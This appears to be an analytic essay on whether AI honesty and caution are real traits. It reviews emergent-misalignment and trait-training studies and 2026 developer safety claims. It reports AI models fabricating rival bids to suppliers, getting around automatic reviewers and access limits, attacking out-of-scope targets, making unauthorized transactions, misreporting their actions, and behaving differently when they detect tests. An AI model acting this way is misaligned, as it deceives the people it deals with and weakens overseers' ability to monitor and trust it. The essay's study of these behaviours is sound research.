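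Nadaf then removed this shared part from the model's activity throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise led to 27.7% misaligned answers. This reduced the figure to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results come closer to showing a common cause than any correlation does, but two other results weaken the case. Removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the intervention may have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread to other settings. The original experiment's informative contrast between insecure code and the educational version also did not reappear in this model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0%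 after training on the educational version.

### A character learned from text

The persona selection model is one explanation of why training a language model in one narrow setting can change how it behaves in others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, begins with how models are trained. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next words of a vast number of documents. To predict what a person in a story or a web forum will write next, it has to represent that person's aims, beliefs and manner, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read.

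On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the model starts by giving a 99% chance to an honest Assistant and a 1% chance to a dishonest one. When misleading a customer would be advantageous, the honest character does it 1% of the time and the dishonest one 50% of the time. One example in which the Assistant misleads a customer raises the probability of the dishonest character from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If both characters treat suppliers as they treat customers, the expected rate of misleading suppliers rises from 1.5% to 17% and then to 48%, although neither example involved a supplier.

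Suppose the customer in the example had asked the Assistant to play a crooked shopkeeper. Both characters would have agreed, so the example would not favor either. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in the same way. If the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

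Real training adjusts weights rather than calculating probabilities for a list of characters, but the claim is that it has a similar effect. As evidence from inside models, Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. But Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward the theory.

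A trait realist could use the theory to argue that the common cause is the model's representation of the Assistant's character. If the model represents the Assistant as honest, that should shape its replies to both customers and suppliers. Marks and colleagues make this kind of inference when they suggest that, because Claude prefers not to answer harmful queries, we can predict that it would not want its developer to retrain it to answer them.

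But the theory places the trait in the character, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the character explains. If the underlying model had aims of its own and played the Assistant to serve them, the company could not predict the model's behavior from the Assistant's honesty alone. The theory is also hard to refute. When a model outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few competent people would make, they attribute it to the model's limited ability to portray the character. They may be right, but correct predictions are weaker evidence for a theory that can also explain away odd behavior.

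### Four constitutions in a small model

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behavior learned through narrow training also spreads. They borrow Goodman's word "projectability" for how well trained behavior carries over to situations unlike those in training.

Researchers started from Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any regard for safety. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench. They then wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles. Under the consequentialist constitution, the assistant judges acts by their results. Under the deontological one, it follows duties that good results can't override. Under the virtue one, it aims for excellence of character, and under the subordinate one, it leaves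 its ultimate goals to human authority.

To create training examples, the researchers had the helpful model answer a harmful request. A much larger model then criticized and rewrote the answer in line with one of the constitutions, and the researchers paired the final version with the request. Each run used 1,000 examples, half about ordinary helpfulness and half about safety. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad runs, but only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow runs. The researchers removed requests about chemical and biological harm from the harassment examples, and checked that the illegal-acts examples contained no misinformation, so that they could test each narrow model on a kind of harm absent from its training examples.

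The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment only, all requests | Harassment only, chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, all requests | Illegal acts only, misinformation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
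| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |
| No safety training | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

Every narrowly trained model did far better than the starting model, even on the kind of harm missing from its training. However, the ranking of the constitutions depended on the training. The virtue model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. On misinformation, the virtue, consequentialist and deontological models were about equal after broad training, but the consequentialist model was clearly worse than the other two after training on illegal acts alone. So a developer can't rely on results in familiar cases to choose the constitution that will do best in unfamiliar ones.

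Some of these changes in rank may be due to chance. The researchers sampled five replies to each request and treated them as independent in their significance tests, although replies to the same request tend to be alike. On harassment training, the consequentialist model leads the virtue model by 3.5 percentage points. If the five replies always agreed, the effective sample size would be 240, and that lead would be only about one standard error. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and a second run might rank the constitutions differently.

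HarmBench can't show whether the models acquired different characters, because all four constitutions recommend refusing. The researchers therefore asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The starting model's answers fitted utilitarianism 61% of the time and deontology 63% of the time. After training only on examples about refusing to help with harassment, the consequentialist model's answers fitted utilitarianism 84% of the time and deontology 32% of the time, while the deontological model's answers fitted utilitarianism 35% of the time and deontology 96% of the time. The training had changed answers to abstract moral questions in opposite directions for the two constitutions, which a single "good assistant" character would not explain.

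These are answers about the model itself, though, and such answers have predicted behavior poorly. The rewritten refusals also gave reasons, citing bad outcomes under one constitution and duty under the other, so the models may have learned ways of talking about ethics without learning to act on them. The other two constitutions produced less distinctive results. The starting model's answers already fit virtue ethics 93% of the time, and the broadly trained subordinate model mostly hedged.

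A seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 is also very different from the models that companies now use as agents. If post-training selects from characters learned in pre-training, it has a wider range to select from in a larger model trained on more text. A constitution might affect behavior in more settings in such a model, and the ranking of the four might well be different. The researchers note that they tried only two narrow kinds of training and want to see many more combinations tested.

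### Rewarding good behavior in one domain

OpenAI ran a much larger experiment of the same type on more capable models. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training strengthens those that score well. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and care about risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested them in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. In one health conversation, a user asks about a study the assistant cited earlier but the user can't find, and a clear retraction scores well.

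These conversations made up 5% of the training material, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual mixture. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual mixture alone. On 53 evaluations that other teams and researchers had built for other purposes, the model trained with the added conversations did better on 44. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations and its losses on three.

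Two further runs tested whether the gains extended to topics left out of the added training conversations. In one, the researchers left out every conversation about health and science, and the model still improved on evaluations of health advice. In the other, all the added conversations were about health, and the model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On Betley and colleagues' questions testing for general misalignment, the gain was small and could be due to chance.

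The researchers also tested whether the training conversations alone caused the improvement. When they trained on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, but where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

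Another worry is that the model had only become better at recognizing tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used prompts from real use, but its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test recognition may not be the reason, since the evaluations differ in other ways, but a company should expect a gain nearer 3.6 points in ordinary use.

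To test whether the gains lasted, the researchers first used prompts that steered the models toward bad medical advice. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to be careful helped both models equally, so the trait training had not made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

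They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, much as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The table shows the change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health advice | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
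| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad health advice nearly as readily as the other model, but the damage spread much less to its other behavior. This comparison is weaker than the earlier ones because the model in the middle column had not gone through reinforcement learning. Any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's behavior harder to change, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

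### What the spread depends on

When training in one domain changes a model's behavior in another, the cause may be a similarity between the domains rather than the stronger general trait a realist would infer. In the table of constitutions, models trained only on harassment gave harmful replies to 32–44% of chemical and biological requests, compared with 5–14% for models trained only on illegal acts. The researchers had filtered chemical and biological requests out of the harassment examples but not out of the illegal-acts examples. Illegal acts and chemical and biological requests are also closely related categories. For example, one of the chemical and biological test requests asks where to buy party drugs.

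*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment also spreads unevenly across questions. The more a model's internal activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training prompts, the more similarly the training affected the two. This fits a model that extends what it has learned to similar prompts, without any general trait. Similar wording can't explain everything, since training on insecure code had different effects from training on the same code presented as part of a security course, though the two look almost identical. But a similarity that the model represents internally, such as that someone might do harm in both situations, is harder to distinguish from a trait.

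The difference matters most for forecasting. If the spread depends on resemblance, the assistant will become less truthful as situations become less like those in training, and the company needs to know how closely negotiations resemble the training domains. If a general trait causes the spread, resemblance should matter little. The health-only run is the strongest evidence for a general trait, because coding tasks and medical conversations have little in common on the surface. But Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the training and the evaluations may both call for honest reporting of what one has done, which they see as part of their hypothesis and not only as a weakness in the test. A supplier who asks whether there is a cheaper offer also wants an honest report, but in this case a true answer would cost the assistant's own company money.

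Another possibility is that the training moved several narrow tendencies together. In every run where OpenAI rewarded the traits, it rewarded many kinds of good behavior, so truthfulness and caution could each have carried over from health to coding separately. Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned training moves several features at once. Chen and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found that even an internal direction for "evil" breaks down into narrower parts such as manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore proposes measuring eight misaligned behaviors separately instead of using one overall rate.

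This possibility is a reason to doubt that the model has a single trait of good character, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has a trait of honesty. The company needs honesty toward customers and honesty toward suppliers to have the same cause, but it doesn't need honesty and caution to share one. A direct test would reward only truthfulness toward customers, then measure truthfulness in negotiations, where lying is advantageous. None of the experiments above did this.

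If later training selects a character, as in the persona selection model, something in the conversation might select a different one. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found emotional conversations could move a model away from the part of its internal activity that corresponds to the Assistant, and that its behavior then became less like the Assistant's. OpenAI's harmful instructions lowered the trait-trained model's score by about a quarter, which was less than they lowered the comparison model's.

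Some characters may also appear only in certain contexts. *Knowingly Wrong* describes an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehave only when certain words or circumstances are present. Adding harmless examples to the training data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterward and inoculation prompting all removed the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training context. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of label to its code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added the label when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Training can therefore make a model's behavior depend on whether it is being tested, and a clean record can't rule out that kind of dependence. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues,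 2026) also shows that models can behave equally safely but differ internally.

A context-dependent character can still be a real disposition, but it covers fewer situations than the word "honest" suggests. Whether the purchasing agent is honest depends on which character a negotiation brings out. Much of what people write about negotiating describes buyers who bluff, and a model trained on such text may associate being a good buyer with bluffing. An instruction to get the lowest price could strengthen that association, even in an assistant whose training made it truthful with customers. The training experiments make it more plausible that honesty can carry over to such a job, but they don't show that it will survive instructions that reward dishonesty.

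## What a claim that a model is honest or cautious commits its maker to

The company can't run training experiments on the assistant it is buying, so it has to rely partly on what the maker says about it. Makers claim much more in some statements than in others. A buyer who reads a summary of tests as a description of character will expect more than the maker has claimed.

### What developers claimed in 2026

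OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. One of the main points of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is that the model "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier OpenAI model. The evidence is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer report on the model's tests, and the table gives some of the results.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
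| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made an unauthorized transaction in a simulated workplace | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Did something a user would strongly object to in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI's claim therefore compares two models on a set of tests, most of them deliberately difficult. The Filipino version of the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, goes further and calls the model the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, although none of the tests in the table included another company's model.

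Even the comparison with Sol depends on the test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use.

OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning had become a poorer guide to its misbehavior, which makes the model harder to monitor. It said it was releasing the model anyway because Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol, and that these results "make us confident in still deploying this model". But doing better than Sol is a reason for confidence only if Sol was nearly safe enough, and OpenAI says in the same document that earlier models' misbehavior was severe in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's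 tool use for outside customers, but it calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection and says there is no substitute for it.

Anthropic made a similar argument in July in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It said that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had judged very low, and that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This reasoning is sound if the judgment about Fable 5 was right. Less than six weeks later, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If the same uncertainty applies to Fable 5, the verdict on Opus 5 has to change too, though nobody has found anything new in Opus 5 itself.

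Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to a claim about character, under the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Besides citing test results, Anthropic argues from experience with earlier models and from what training rewards. It also argues separately that the model could not have undermined the assessment. A maker who claims that a model lacks a bad trait needs that last argument, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could produce the same results.

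Even a true claim about a model's character does not settle whether the model is safe to release. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model its best-aligned so far by a wide margin and also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both statements can be true, because if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage each time, the expected damage is 2.5 times as large.

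*Claude's Constitution* is a statement of aims, and the claim that it shapes Claude's behavior could be true even if the effect were small.

### "No new concerning properties" and a simulated supplier

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business and tries to make as much money as it can. The model has to negotiate with suppliers, so its task is similar to the purchasing agent's.

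Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had used deception to win. It found no such deception by Opus 4.8, though that model performed worse and still joined price cartels. Later models used deception again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Opus 5 then reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

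Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 had no new concerning properties doesn't contradict this, because Fable 5 had already invented a rival offer, and the statement was part of an assessment of severe risks, not of honesty in business. But a buyer who took it to mean that Opus 5 would be truthful with suppliers would have been wrong about how it behaved in the simulation. TechRepublic adds that a simulation can't prove the model would behave the same way in a real business. Still, a company that concluded from watching Opus 4.8 negotiate that "Claude" was honest with suppliers would have had to change its mind within months.

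### Propensities in the EU's code

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They may choose other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives August 2, 2026 as the date when enforcement would begin. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers severe risks, is only for providers of models with "systemic risk".

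Those providers have to look at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When assessing these and other risks, they must consider the model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (present invented information as fact), and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do.

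In this use, a propensity is a possible source of risk. A provider could describe the tendency to hallucinate by reporting how often a model hallucinates on a defined set of questions, without saying what causes it. Romero and colleagues cite the code to support a stronger idea, that propensities are "key constructs to explain and predict AI behavior". A hallucination rate can help predict behavior, but a provider would have to say something about the cause to explain that behavior.

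The code covers models and not the AI systems that others build with them. A provider might therefore measure a model's tendency correctly and still be wrong about how a company's purchasing agent will behave, because the company supplies the agent's instructions, memory and tools. The signatories also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, but methods for measuring propensities are still immature. Romero and colleagues wrote each test item to suit a certain range of a propensity on a seven-level scale. When another model estimated the ranges for 8,374 items, its estimate matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of them and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This check tests only the quality of the items.

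### Six claims about one purchasing agent

A maker can make stronger or weaker claims about the same assistant, and the table orders them by how much they assert. A stronger claim is not always more useful, because a narrow claim about the job a buyer needs done can help more than a broad claim with weak evidence.

| Claim | What the maker asserts | Evidence it needs | Forecast it licenses | How it fails |
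| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of past tests | Reviewers found no lies in 3,000 customer conversations. | The conversations, the definition of a lie and the reviewers' error rate | None by itself | The reviewers missed lies or defined them too narrowly. |
| Comparison on the same tests | It lied less often than assistant B in the same staged negotiations. | Both assistants' results under identical conditions | It will do better than B in similar tests. | The order changes with the test or the instructions. |
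| Rate over a defined domain | It lies in at most 0.1% of this product's customer conversations. | A random sample from the domain | The rate in further conversations from that domain | The mix of conversations changes, or reviewers miss lies. |
| Tendency under named conditions | It invents no rival offers when its instructions forbid them. | Tests with and without the instruction | Its behavior in similar jobs with that instruction | Some other condition was responsible. |
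| Validated predictor | Assistants that score well on this test have lied less to suppliers. | Scores, then later behavior, for many assistants in purchasing jobs | The likely lying rate of a new assistant in such a job | Developers train for the test, or the job changes. |
| Real trait with a stated range | One property makes it truthful with customers and suppliers, up to stated limits. | Experiments that change the property and shift all these behaviors, and tests at the limits | Its behavior in untested kinds of situation within the range | The property is narrower than its name, or the limits are wrong. |

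A record is easy to defend because it concerns only what has already happened. Astra's result on the planted target is one such record. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that such results do not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company can use a record to check the maker's work, for instance by reading some of the 3,000 conversations itself.

A comparison helps the company choose between assistants, but the gap between them may depend on the setup. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol made unauthorized transactions 5.6 times as often as Astra. When OpenAI gave both models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate was 7.4% and Astra's was 4.3%, so the ratio fell to 1.7. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had a rate of 4.6% with the policy, almost the same as Astra's. A company that plans to use the policy has much less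 reason to prefer Astra than the first comparison suggests.

The last row of OpenAI's results is a rate over a defined domain. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees, in the same kind of simulation that Williams and colleagues had tested. An automatic monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. From sampling error alone, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%. A difference in how often the monitor catches each model could matter more. If it caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 50% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 68 for Astra, a drop of 16% instead of 53%. For the drop to disappear, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra as to catch Sol. That would be a large difference, and OpenAI's production monitor also sees actions, which reveal many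 severe kinds of misbehavior. But because Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information, OpenAI would need to estimate the monitor's error rate for each model separately. OpenAI also warns that the results are less informative about outside customers, whose tasks differ from its employees'.

A similar concern applies to other system cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same family of models as the one being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

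A tendency described together with its conditions is an if–then profile. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its maker could claim that Astra rarely attacks out-of-scope targets in such challenges when the scope is explicit. The claim should include an upper limit, since 2 in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. It should also mention that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The equivalent experiment for the purchasing agent would run the same negotiations with and without an instruction never to mention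 an offer the company doesn't have.

Validating a predictor requires comparing scores with what assistants later did. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with 360 questions. Half could not be answered from the accompanying text, so a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge should matter a great deal. When they predicted which questions models would get right, using that tendency as well as ability raised average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.689, where 0.5 is guessing. (These figures are for models they had not pushed toward either extreme of the tendency.) A company would probably want a stronger relationship before relying on a score to choose its purchasing agent. It would also need outcomes from purchasing, such as the results of many models in Vending-Bench and their later conduct with real suppliers.

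A maker who says a model has a real trait has to state the range of situations the trait covers and show that the same property produces the behavior throughout that range. One way to find a limit is to increase what the assistant could gain by lying. Suppose it never invents a rival offer when doing so would save $1,000, but does so in 2% of negotiations when it would save $10,000 and in 15% when it would save $100,000. The maker could then claim that the assistant is truthful in negotiations with up to about $1,000 at stake, but that is only a tendency under named conditions. To claim a trait, the maker would also have to show that the same property makes the assistant truthful with customers, for instance by training truthfulness in one setting and checking whether it changes in the other. Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard for such tests from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted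 researchers to put a theory in "grave danger" of failing. A hundred more customer conversations would put the trait claim in almost no danger, but one negotiation with $100,000 at stake could refute it.

### Whether relying on a claim commits the maker to a real trait

A realist can argue that a maker commits itself to a trait being real as soon as it relies on a claim about that trait to predict behavior in an unseen situation. Suppose a maker says it expects its assistant to be honest with suppliers because the assistant was honest with customers, but denies that anything in the model connects the two. Then the maker has no reason for its expectation. It can avoid this problem by saying it has only reported some test results, but not if it also uses those results to justify selling the assistant for any job a customer thinks of.

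Developers' practice seems to support the realist. OpenAI writes that it trains Astra to "develop judgment that generalizes to new situations". It releases the model for tasks that nobody has listed, so no collection of rates over defined domains could cover them all. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate why a later model did worse and to keep refining the underlying model. That plan makes sense only if the model's behavior has causes that engineers can change.

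The opposing view is that a forecast needs only a stable pattern and a reason to think that the conditions that produced it still hold. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before anyone could explain the tides. A cause inside the model may be specific to one behavior, so OpenAI could find and fix whatever makes a model misreport its work without finding a general trait of honesty.

Critics of realism also say that it makes people overconfident. Suppose a maker is 70% sure that whatever makes its assistant honest with customers also makes it honest in negotiations. If so, the assistant will lie in 0.1% of negotiations, and if not, in 10%. The maker should forecast a rate of 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3%. But if the maker simply says that the assistant is honest, a buyer will reasonably expect something near 0.1%, about a thirtieth of the forecast. Stating a rate would also prompt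 the buyer to ask about the margin of error, which the word "honest" leaves no room for.

A realist can accept the 3% forecast, because the overconfidence comes from treating the hypothesis of a shared property as certain. The forecast itself depends on that hypothesis, since without it a record of customer conversations would be little use for predicting behavior in negotiations.

The realist is right that a forecast commits the forecaster to something real in the running assistant, but that something can be a narrow disposition. Anyone who predicts that Astra will stay in scope when the rules exclude the internet is committed to Astra having a disposition to respect explicit rules in conditions like those of the test. The prediction doesn't require Astra to be careful with customers' money or to report honestly. It becomes a claim about a trait only when the forecaster expects the same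 property to show in many kinds of situation.

A maker commits itself to less if it makes a narrower claim and recommends the assistant only for uses that the claim covers. If it has measured how often the assistant lies to customers, it can recommend the assistant for customer service and say that it has not established how the assistant treats suppliers. If it sells the same assistant as a purchasing agent on that evidence, it is relying on a trait, whether or not it uses the word. At present, claims about specific situations are the better choice for most purposes, because testers can check them within weeks and nobody has yet shown that one property makes a model honest with both its users and the people those users deal with.

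### What a claim about GPT-6.1 Astra's caution would have had to state

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users what it had done. According to Mint, it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is finished.

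OpenAI could make this decision without a theory of the model's character. Poor results on tests of whether a model stays within scope are a good reason to hold it back, even if nobody knows how broad the underlying tendency is. Those results could still mislead, since a model may be careless because the test environment looks artificial. But delaying an acceptable model usually does less harm than releasing one that exceeds its authority.

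The opposite statement, that GPT-6.1 Astra is cautious, would have been much harder to support. The maker would first have had to say what the model is cautious about. If caution meant only a readiness to stop, the model that gives up most easily would score best, because it would rarely exceed its authority. Users want a model that keeps going when a task is difficult but stops at limits people have set. These aims can conflict, so the maker should report both how often the model finishes permitted work and how often it oversteps.

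The maker would also have had to define the cautious response and say what kind of limit it tested, since the UK institute's results for GPT-6 Astra differed so much between explicit and unstated limits. In the institute's tests, the model often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. A tester who counted only requests for permission would have judged it more cautious than one who checked whether it waited for an answer.

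The claim would also need a rate, a threshold and a description of the setup. Jain's statement lists the behaviors that fell short but includes no rates or threshold. The setup includes the model's version, its instructions, and any confirmation policy or monitoring, because each can change the result. The maker should also report how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra, found signs of this in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

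A claim about the purchasing agent that met these requirements might read: "In 600 simulated purchases above its $5,000 limit, this version, with your instructions and e-mail tools, asked for approval and waited for it in 594. It reported its own actions correctly in 597. In 600 further purchases within its limit, it completed 570 without asking for unnecessary approval. It mentioned the possibility of a test in 30 of the 1,200 runs." From these invented figures, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the agent would exceed its limit without approval in no more than about 2% of such purchases, provided that the simulated suppliers are realistic and that the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. If the maker adds that the agent is cautious, it also makes a claim about situations that none of the 1,200 purchases tested, such as a supplier writing to say that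 its bank details have changed.
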